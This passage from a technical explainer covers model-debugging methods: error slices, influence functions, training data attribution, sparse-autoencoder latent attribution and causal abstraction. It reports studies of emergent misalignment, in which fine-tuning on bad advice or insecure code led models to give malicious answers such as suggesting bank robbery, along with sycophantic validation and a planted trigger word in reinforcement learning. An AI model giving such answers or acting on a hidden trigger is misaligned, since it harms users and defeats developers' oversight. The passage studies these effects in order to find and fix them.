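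SHAP gives each of the ten misjudged applicants 5/12 for savings, −1/12 for history and 7/24 for postcode. The postcode score might make a reader suspicious, but the scores would be the same if all ten approvals had been correct, because SHAP uses only the model and the baseline. Slice discovery can find the mistake because it uses the experts' labels.

The example also helps explain why the method returns so many slices. On a task with five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small standard network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, which are larger public models. Many of these slices overlap, so there may be far fewer separate faults. Some slices are easy to understand. ResNet18 tended to confuse white teddy bears with polar bears, and BLIP often mistook black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

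### Slices without a list of attributes

HiBug2 can only find slices that its attributes describe. The method of Yu and colleagues avoids this by grouping images that resemble each other. A separate, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the program links each image to its 10 nearest neighbours. Write qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among image i's neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The program then gives each of the n images a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights to maximise

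$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n.$$

The left-hand sum rewards picking images with a high loss, and the right-hand sum rewards picking images that are each other's neighbours. The number λ sets the balance between them, and α limits the size of the slice, usually to 1% or 5% of the data. The images with the largest weights form the slice.

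Yu and colleagues tried this on a network that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The network correctly classified 76.4% of the blond people overall but only 33.8% of those in the slice the method found, and the sampled pictures from that slice all showed men. An older method, Spotlight, found a slice with even lower accuracy (26.3%), but its images were less alike. In a street-scene dataset, the slice for missed pedestrians consisted of pictures taken at night.

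A person still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang et al. (2025) criticise earlier methods of this type because their slices are regions in a network's internal space and needn't match any concept people recognise.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size or the background, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the prediction on misclassified images, clusters those images by their concept predictions, and labels each cluster with the concepts that best account for it.

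The team tested CB-SLICE on data with known slices, including bird pictures in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. They took the ten images that each method placed most confidently in a slice and counted how many belonged to the best-matching known slice. With one version of the bottleneck model, the average share was 83% for CB-SLICE, 62% for Domino, an older clustering method, and 25% for HiBug2. The researchers already knew these slices, but real error slices have no ground truth, as Chen and colleagues point out in the HiBug2 paper, because people can describe the same images in very different ways.

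### Whether fixing a slice improves the model

An obvious repair is to collect more training data like the slice. Yu and colleagues simulated this by moving matching images from the validation data to the training data and retraining the network. For comparison, they also retrained it with the same number of randomly chosen images. They measured accuracy on whichever annotated group the network handled worst:

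| Dataset | Original | Random images added | Slice images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 37.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.3% | 50.0% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy hardly changed for the photographs (95.3% to 95.4%) and rose from 86.7% to 88.7% for the X-rays. This is good evidence that teams can use slices to choose the most useful data to collect, although a team without a ready supply of matching images would have to find and label them.

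HiBug2's gains over random data were smaller. Adding 500 images chosen from its worst slices raised ResNet18's accuracy on the bears from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more data.

Repairing one slice can also lower accuracy on others. Chen and colleagues trained the network further on 20 images matching the slice of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of its tags. But accuracy on slices that shared neither tag fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, probably because the network had overfitted to the new images.

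### What slices can't find

Slice discovery needs labelled examples on which the model fails, and these may not exist. A lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan, so wrongful refusals are hard to label. The validation data may also share the training data's flaw. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that this is common, and that it keeps accuracy high while the model relies on a shortcut. For example, the bird-and-dog network from 2020 was 97% accurate on new pictures with the planted backgrounds, so a search of its few errors there would probably have missed the shortcut. The heat maps did highlight the background.

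*FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that a fixed dataset also has few examples of some combinations, which makes it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure. HiBug2 tries to predict slices beyond the validation data by replacing a tag in a known slice with a similar one. On the predicted slices, performance was between 7.6% and 64.6% lower than overall, depending on the task.

Finally, a slice shows where a model fails but not why. The network may do poorly on blond men because the training data contained few of them, because some were mislabeled, or because it learned to associate blond hair with women. These causes need different repairs. Similarly, the zoo fence in the bear pictures might itself cause BLIP's errors, or it might just tend to appear alongside something else that does.

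CB-SLICE partly explains its network's errors. The network classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't account for the errors. In one slice, the network had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. But the method works only for a concept bottleneck model whose concepts cover the actual cause.

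The cause of an error is often in the training data, where neither a heat map nor a slice of validation images will show it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a planted patch that served as a shortcut during training. Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, could not reveal the patch in a misclassified test picture because that picture didn't contain it. Finding the patch required tracing the error back to the training images that had influenced it.

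## Tracing harmful answers to training data

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to training examples, so the loan model now needs a training history. Suppose a program learned the rule S and (H or P) from old records. For each of the eight kinds of applicant, it looks up the recorded decisions and approves if most were approvals.

Five of the records are for applicants with savings and a favoured postcode but no clean history. The lender refused all five, but a clerk recorded three as approved, so the vote is three to two for approval. Deleting one wrong record produces a tie. Deleting two leaves one approval against two refusals, so the program refuses these applicants and the whole rule becomes S and H.

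SHAP can't identify the clerk's mistakes because its scores depend only on the trained model and the baseline. An error slice would identify the right group of applicants, but not the three records.

### How an influence function works

Influence functions help find the training examples behind a harmful answer. They use gradients to estimate how deleting each example would change the answer, without retraining the model. Measuring the change directly would mean retraining the language model once per example. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

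Training chooses the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Suppose one example z gets a little extra weight ε:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

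H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Now let φ be a number that measures the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. By the chain rule, the influence of z on φ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla\varphi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing z lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in φ is −I(z)/n. The three factors do different jobs:

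- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the example's own loss. The example pulls the parameters in the opposite direction, towards a lower loss on itself.
- H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement. Where the average loss curves steeply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and they barely move. Where it is flat, the same pull moves them a long way.
- ∇φ is the direction in parameter space that strengthens the behaviour. The score is positive if the example moves the parameters that way.

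In the loan model, the group of five records has a single parameter θ, the share of approvals, and the program approves if θ is above ½. Training minimises the average of ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a recorded approval and 0 for a refusal. This gives θ̂ = 0.6 and H = 1. If φ is θ, a wrongly recorded approval has a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so its influence is +0.4. The predicted effect of removing it is −0.4/5 = −0.08.

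| Records removed | Predicted θ | θ after retraining | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | Approve |
| One wrong record | 0.52 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Two wrong records | 0.44 | 0.33 | Refuse |
| All three wrong records | 0.36 | 0.00 | Refuse |
| One correct record | 0.72 | 0.75 | Approve |

The estimate is good for one record and poor for three, because the formula describes a tiny change in weight and adds up the individual effects. It fails completely if the clerk got all five records wrong, because θ̂ is then 1, every gradient is zero and every record has zero influence. Zero is correct for each record alone, since removing any one of them changes nothing, but the five together are the entire cause.

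Something similar happens in language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts, so that only known documents could be the source of its answers. A common version of the influence function had a recall of 0.70 when one document taught each fact, but only 0.45 when 50 differently worded documents did. This is partly because the standard loss has almost no gradient at words the model already predicts with confidence. Switching to a loss without this property, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

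### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. The crudest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score compares the gradient of the training example directly with the gradient of the behaviour. K-FAC keeps some of the curvature by treating each layer separately and building its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means storing about 32 million entries instead of 256 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the training data.

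The derivation also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train a network that far, and that its loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers usually make H invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but this slightly changes what the formula estimates. There are therefore good theoretical reasons to expect influence functions to fail on language models, but experiments are needed to measure how badly.

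Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates by training small GPT-2-type models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test questions that a model got right only if it had seen those sentences, and checked how many of the sentences were among the ten most influential. The best result was 86%, for sentences with "there are" and a quantifier. The result for reflexives such as "himself" was only 30%, although a plain keyword search found those sentences perfectly. For facts, the result was at most 35%.

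Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, though, 66% of the top sentences mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior caused by training a language model on narrow bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o suggested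 freelance work before this training and robbing a bank after training on bad car advice.

The misalignment comes from the bad answers in the training data, not from fine-tuning itself. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on subtly harmful medical advice, and 22.9% of its answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with 0.4% after fine-tuning on good medical advice. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 20.7% and 0%.

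A developer who computed attribution scores for the request about money would get a number for each word, but the same words had led to harmless suggestions before the fine-tuning. The training data had changed, and the developer would want to know which of its thousands of examples caused the harmful answers.

### From one answer to a concept

φ is usually the loss or log-probability of one or a few harmful answers. But an answer has many properties besides being harmful. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When they grouped the influential training examples by topic, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

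Their alternative is to choose a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents the trait itself, such as "evil". The direction can come from a simple probe or from a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts). Writing a(x) for the activity at one layer when the model processes the text x, they replace φ with

$$\varphi_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x),$$

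which measures how active the trait is, and leave the rest of the influence function alone. For the answer about revenge, the top groups now included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

This takes as much computation as before, but Kowal and colleagues also show that much cheaper scores follow from it by successive approximation:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix.
2. Use the chain rule to express both gradients through the activity a. If J is the matrix of derivatives of a with respect to the parameters, the score becomes −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z).
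3. Replace the product J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z). The test question no longer plays any part.
4. The remaining gradient describes how training on z would shift the activity. Approximate this shift by the activity on the training answer minus the activity on the answer the model would currently give. The resulting score is called the projection difference.
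5. Leave out the model's current answer as well. The score is then just vᵀa(z), the vector filter, which measures how strongly the training example itself activates the trait.

The third step is drastic because that product contains all the information about how training on one text changes the model's activity on another. The fifth step causes a more specific problem, because an example that activates the trait scores highly even if the model would already have given much the same answer and so has little to learn from it.

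### Filter, retrain, judge

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on the mixtures, scored every training example, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

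Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training only on the top 10–20% often made the model more evil than training on all the data did. With insecure code, Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score near 1 after training on the full mixture, and about ten times that after training on a subset chosen by influence.

Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions throughout. The scores that take little compute did well, sometimes best, when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice did. They were much less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This makes sense because wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil, so its effect on the model's character is hard to see in the model's activity.

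The team also timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Score based on | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients and curvature, for harmful test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and curvature, for the trait direction | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activity on the training answer and on the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activity on the training answer | 57 |

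The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function, and the real gap is larger because these times exclude inverting the Hessian.

The vector filter also did well on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may come from using less data, and all of them are low on a scale of 100.

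### When all the advice is bad

A mixture of good and bad examples is a fairly easy test, because a tool that detects bad advice could filter it out without measuring influence. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared influence functions with such a tool, a safety classifier called WildGuard. On a half-and-half mixture, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly and was a strong filter. It is harder to determine whether some bad examples matter more than others.

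They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it bad. About 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Next they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
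| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

So the examples do differ, in a way that influence functions detected and the classifier mostly missed. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the team trained separate models on each tenth of the data, those trained on more influential examples tended to have higher misalignment rates.

However, the filter is a weak repair. Removing the worst fifth of the data left a model that still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and training on just 5% of the data produced them at about the same rate as training on all of it. The dataset is more like the group of five wrong loan records than the group of three. Most examples have much the same effect on the model, so those left after a developer removes some can still produce the behavior.

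The most influential examples also differ between models. Scores from training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but the correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores. A developer therefore can't compute the scores once on a small public model and expect them to work as well on other models.

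The team also could not work out what made an example influential. They had a language model rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but only moderately so. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

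### Reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used a fixed set of examples. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training. It produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training reinforces those that score better than the others. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting with a planted behaviour. When a prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz", a small Qwen model learned to answer with "QZXBT". Early in training, some answers containing that string received a bonus reward, and a good attribution method should identify those answers.

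Several gradient-based methods seemed to work, identifying the training steps responsible for the harmful answers at over four times the rate expected by chance. But so did a control that ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without considering the behaviour. On two of the three training runs, the control matched or beat the best of these methods.

In this kind of training, a group of answers contributes nothing to the gradient if they all get the same reward. The bonus made rewards unequal, which produced large gradients during the steps when it was active. The methods had therefore identified when the model was learning, which is much less useful than identifying what taught it the behaviour.

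Scoring individual answers didn't solve the problem. In one run, the main method scored 0.62 at separating answers with the behaviour from those without it, better than the 0.5 expected by chance. When Nautiyal generated a new batch of answers from the same saved model, the score fell to 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance. This is a strong reason to distrust any result from a single run, but the test covers only one small model and an artificial behaviour, so it doesn't prove that attribution fails under reinforcement learning in general.

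### Why retraining decides

Different attribution methods often rank the same training data differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. They used one method's scores to predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only between methods of the same family, such as two gradient-based methods. Even influence functions and Concept Influence, which use the same Hessian, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets.

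One way to choose between methods is to hide known bad examples in a large benign dataset and see which method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful examples made up 3.5% of the top ten for ordinary influence functions and 99.3% for the paper's own method, which compares the model's internal activity and its gradients.

Detecting harmful training examples is not the same as finding the ones that most affect the model's harmful answers. WildGuard was better than influence functions at telling good advice from bad in the mixed dataset, but influence functions were at least as good at choosing which examples to remove.

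An attribution score is a prediction about what the model would do if its training data were different. Retraining on the changed data tests this prediction directly, without relying on a Hessian, a gradient or a researcher's idea of what a harmful example looks like. This test matters because the predictions can be poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

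The test needs a control that removes the same number of other examples. In a closely related earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the answers that had received a bonus, and the frequency of the planted behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random answers made no difference. This showed that the answers with a bonus caused the behaviour, although the gradient methods couldn't reliably identify them.

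Chance also affects every training run, so one retrained model isn't enough. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter, varying the starting values and the order of the data. This is practical for a few thousand examples and a 7-billion-parameter model, but not for repeating the original training of a large language model to check a list of suspicious documents. Retraining also tests the removed examples as a group, so some of them may have been harmless.

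In a study by Vetter and colleagues, a plausible attribution failed when tested. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to emergent misalignment. As expected, many of the top documents featured villains, manipulators and stories of domination. The researchers then lightly edited these documents into answers to questions and fine-tuned models on them. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model that reached this rate was also incoherent about a third of the time.

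When the model was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4% with little incoherence. With random documents as the source, a comparable model reached only 4.0%. The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the form of the text, and it isn't clear whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference. Fine-tuning on the documents also only indirectly tests whether they shaped the features. A direct test would add or remove the documents during the original training, which was beyond the team's budget.

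## Finding the mechanism inside a language model

Retraining can show which examples led a model to give harmful answers, but not what the model computes when it gives one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by looking for the intermediate values that a trained network calculates and how it combines them to produce an answer. Attribution to the inputs can't reveal these, because different internal calculations can give exactly the same outputs.

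### Two programs for one rule

The lender could program its rule in at least two ways:

- The first version computes h = (H or P), and then approves if S and h are both true.
- The second version computes p = (H and S) and q = (S and P), and then approves if p or q is true.

Both versions approve the same three kinds of applicant and refuse the other five. SHAP depends only on the outputs and the baseline, so the applicant with none of the three features gets SHAP values of −5/24, −1/12 and −1/12 under either version. Querying the model on all eight kinds of applicant reveals the entire rule but not which version the lender runs.

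To find out, we have to intervene in the program while it runs. We can use two refused applicants, one with only a clean history (S = 0, H = 1, P = 0) and one with only savings (S = 1, H = 0, P = 0). We run the program on the first applicant and record its internal values. Then we run it on the second, replacing its internal values with the recorded ones.

| | Recorded values | Normal values for the second applicant | Decision after overwriting |
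|---|---|---|---|
| First version | h = 1 | h = 0 | Approve |
| Second version | p = 0, q = 0 | p = 0, q = 0 | Refuse |

The first version computes h without using savings, so transferring h can combine one applicant's clean history with the other's savings. The second version has no such value to transfer, because p and q are both 0 for anyone without savings.

This matters to anyone who wants to edit the program. Deleting q stops the second version from using postcodes, but the first version has no internal value that handles only postcodes.

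Trained networks can differ in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Depending on small changes to the training settings or the starting weights, some networks learned a known algorithm, "Clock", and others learned a new one, "Pizza". Some ran several algorithms in parallel. If two of these networks answer every sum correctly, any attribution computed from their answers alone will be the same for both networks.

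### Patching, circuits and causal abstraction

Activation patching means replacing some of a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, with those from another input to see whether the output changes. For example, a language model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A researcher might suspect that certain activations record whether the giver was named first or second. The researcher replaces them with the activations from a sentence in which the giver was named first. If the suspicion is right, the model should now answer "Kristi".

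If patching activations changes the output, those activations carry information that the rest of the network uses. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, since another part of the network may perform the same function.

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. They test it by disabling everything else, usually by fixing the other activations at zero or at their averages. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network then give different outputs. A low error shows that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but researchers still have to work out what its parts compute.

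In causal abstraction, the researcher guesses which algorithm the network uses and then looks for it in the network. This requires an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network and translates between their values. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, describes this as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

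The usual test copies a variable's value from one input to another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the outputs match. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. The loan model has eight kinds of applicant, which make 64 ordered pairs. If the researcher guesses that the program computes h, the first version matches on all 64. If the program is really the second version and the researcher mistakes p and q together for h, the outputs match on only 40 pairs, or 62.5%. They differ whenever the applicant who supplies the values has a clean history or a favoured postcode and only one of the two applicants has savings.

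In a neural network, a variable may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of a layer's activations that gathers the variable into a few coordinates.

This works for a puzzle about mangoes, where a candidate algorithm is easy to think of, but it is much harder to come up with one for giving malicious advice.

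### OpenAI's search for the cause of harmful answers

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied two OpenAI models without guessing at an algorithm. One model showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

They looked for causes among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild the activity of one layer from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for any one input. Each direction is a latent, and many latents correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. OpenAI's autoencoders typically have 2 million latents.

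In an earlier OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning and picked out the latents whose activity differed most. This method requires a well-behaved version of the model to compare against. A latent can also become more active without causing any harmful answers, so the list may leave out the latents that matter most.

Ablation is a more direct test. Let a be the activity at a middle layer for one word of the prompt, and let d be a latent's direction. The projection x = a·d measures how strongly the activity points in that direction. Ablating the latent means replacing x with x̄ = ā·d, where ā is the average activity over many prompts. The loss L is minus the log-probability of the harmful answer. If ablation raises L, the answer has become less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it.

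With 2 million latents, this would take 2 million runs of the model for each answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimated the effect with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats L as a straight line between x and x̄:

$$\Delta L=L(\bar x)-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,(\bar x-x).$$

If g is the gradient of L with respect to the whole activity a, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂x = g·d. The estimated effect of ablating the latent is then

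$$\delta=-(g\cdot d)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr).$$

One backward pass through the model gives g for every word of the prompt. After that, each latent needs only a little multiplication. Suppose a latent's projection is 3 on some prompt and 1 on average, and its gradient is −0.2. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Ablating the latent should make the answer about a third less likely, because its probability is multiplied by e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

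A latent has a high δ only if it can make the answer more likely and is unusually active on this prompt. The gradient measures only the first condition, so it can give high scores to latents that could have caused the answer but were hardly active.

Many latents with a high δ will have nothing to do with harm. An answer about money needs latents for money and for English grammar whether it recommends freelance work or robbing a bank. The study therefore used prompts to which the model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and paired the two. The model's activity on the prompt is the same in both cases, because it reads the prompt before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ. With g for the bad answer and g′ for the good one, the difference in attribution is

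$$\delta_{\text{bad}}-\delta_{\text{good}}=-\bigl((g-g')\cdot d\bigr)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr).$$

A latent that helps both answers equally gets zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over the words of each prompt and over all the pairs (35 for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation). For each behaviour, they kept the 100 latents with the largest averages.

Several of the top latents for misalignment looked relevant because the words whose directions in the model most resembled theirs included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". These words aren't evidence that the latents cause misalignment, so the latents were then tested by steering, which means adding or removing a latent's direction while the model writes and observing how its behaviour changes. Removing each latent from the misaligned model tested whether that model behaved better, and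 adding it to a separate, well-behaved model tested whether that model behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the answers.

Many of the 100 latents changed the behaviour in the expected direction. The team repeated the steering with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned and the well-behaved model. For both behaviours, fewer of those latents could steer the model in either direction, and their average effect was smaller.

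The same latent ranked first by attribution for both behaviours. Of all the latents tested, it also steered a model most strongly towards each one, with a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. Long, emotionally charged political arguments activated the latent most, and steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

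Some of that effect may be direct, since a grader looking for misalignment will mark down violent rhetoric. The overlap with undesirable validation is more surprising, because endorsing someone's beliefs doesn't obviously require a provocative tone.

### What moving attribution inside the model achieves

The formula for δ is a form of feature attribution that multiplies a gradient by a difference from a baseline. Here the features are latents instead of words, and the baseline is the average activity. Using latents helps because different prompts share latents even when they share few words. The provocative latent can be active both in a prompt containing "money" and in one containing "revenge", so its scores can be averaged across the two, while scores for the two words can't. Averaging over dozens of prompts removes much of the noise.

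Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor where the loss is flat around the current activity, a familiar weakness of gradients. They suggest Integrated Gradients as one refinement.

It can also miss causes when either one alone is enough to produce the output. In a smooth copy of the loan program's second version, the output is p + q − pq. For an applicant with all three features, p and q are both 1 and the gradient for each is 0, so neither gets any credit. That is correct for each one separately, because replacing only p or only q with its average of 1/4 leaves the output at 1. But replacing both lowers the output to 7/16.

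The steering step matters more than how exact the formula is. SHAP users normally stop at the scores, but here researchers use them only to choose which 100 of 2 million latents to test in a compute-heavy steering experiment. A bad estimate may waste some runs or omit a good candidate, but it can't make an ineffective latent steer the model.

Steering a well-behaved model by adding a latent shows that the latent can produce the behaviour, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original answers. Removing the latent from the misaligned model tests this more directly. Even then, one has found only an internal cause. A complete mechanism would also include what activates the latent and how later layers turn it into harmful text.

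### Many explanations for one network

When researchers do claim a complete mechanism, other mechanisms may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

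They first looked for circuits and found 85 with no error. They then interpreted every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They had a similar problem when they started from candidate algorithms. They tested just two and found 159 ways to align them with the network, including some for each algorithm, all with perfect interchange accuracy.

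As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

XOR is an easy test, though, because it has only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale, because a language model has vastly more to compute, should demonstrate it.

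*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem persists, at least in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search found different circuits when the inputs changed slightly, but these circuits were interchangeable. This is a milder problem than the one in the XOR network, because a researcher who finds one of the circuits has still learned something true about the model, but would be wrong to call it the only circuit that does the job.

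How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to suppress harmful answers may be content with any latent that does so reliably. But even a single circuit with zero error isn't enough for someone who wants assurance that the model has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

### Alignments that fit anything

Distributed alignment search restricts itself to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. If the alignment may be any invertible function, one can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

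- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The loan program shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a neural network implements the second version, and its middle layer also carries unused copies of S, H and P. A flexible alignment can compute "H or P" from the copies and label the result h. When the researcher transfers a new value of h, the alignment can translate it into values of p and q that produce the output the first version would give. The network then passes the test for the first version without using that algorithm, because the alignment supplies the missing computation.

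Sutter and colleagues found such alignments in practice, using sentences like the one about the mango and models from Pythia, a family of open language models. With a flexible alignment, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to have learned the task.

Their own experiments offer two partial answers. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not been used to fit the alignment, so testing on new material can expose some of these false fits. Linear alignments also gave more sensible results, coming close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model and improving during training roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear alignments.

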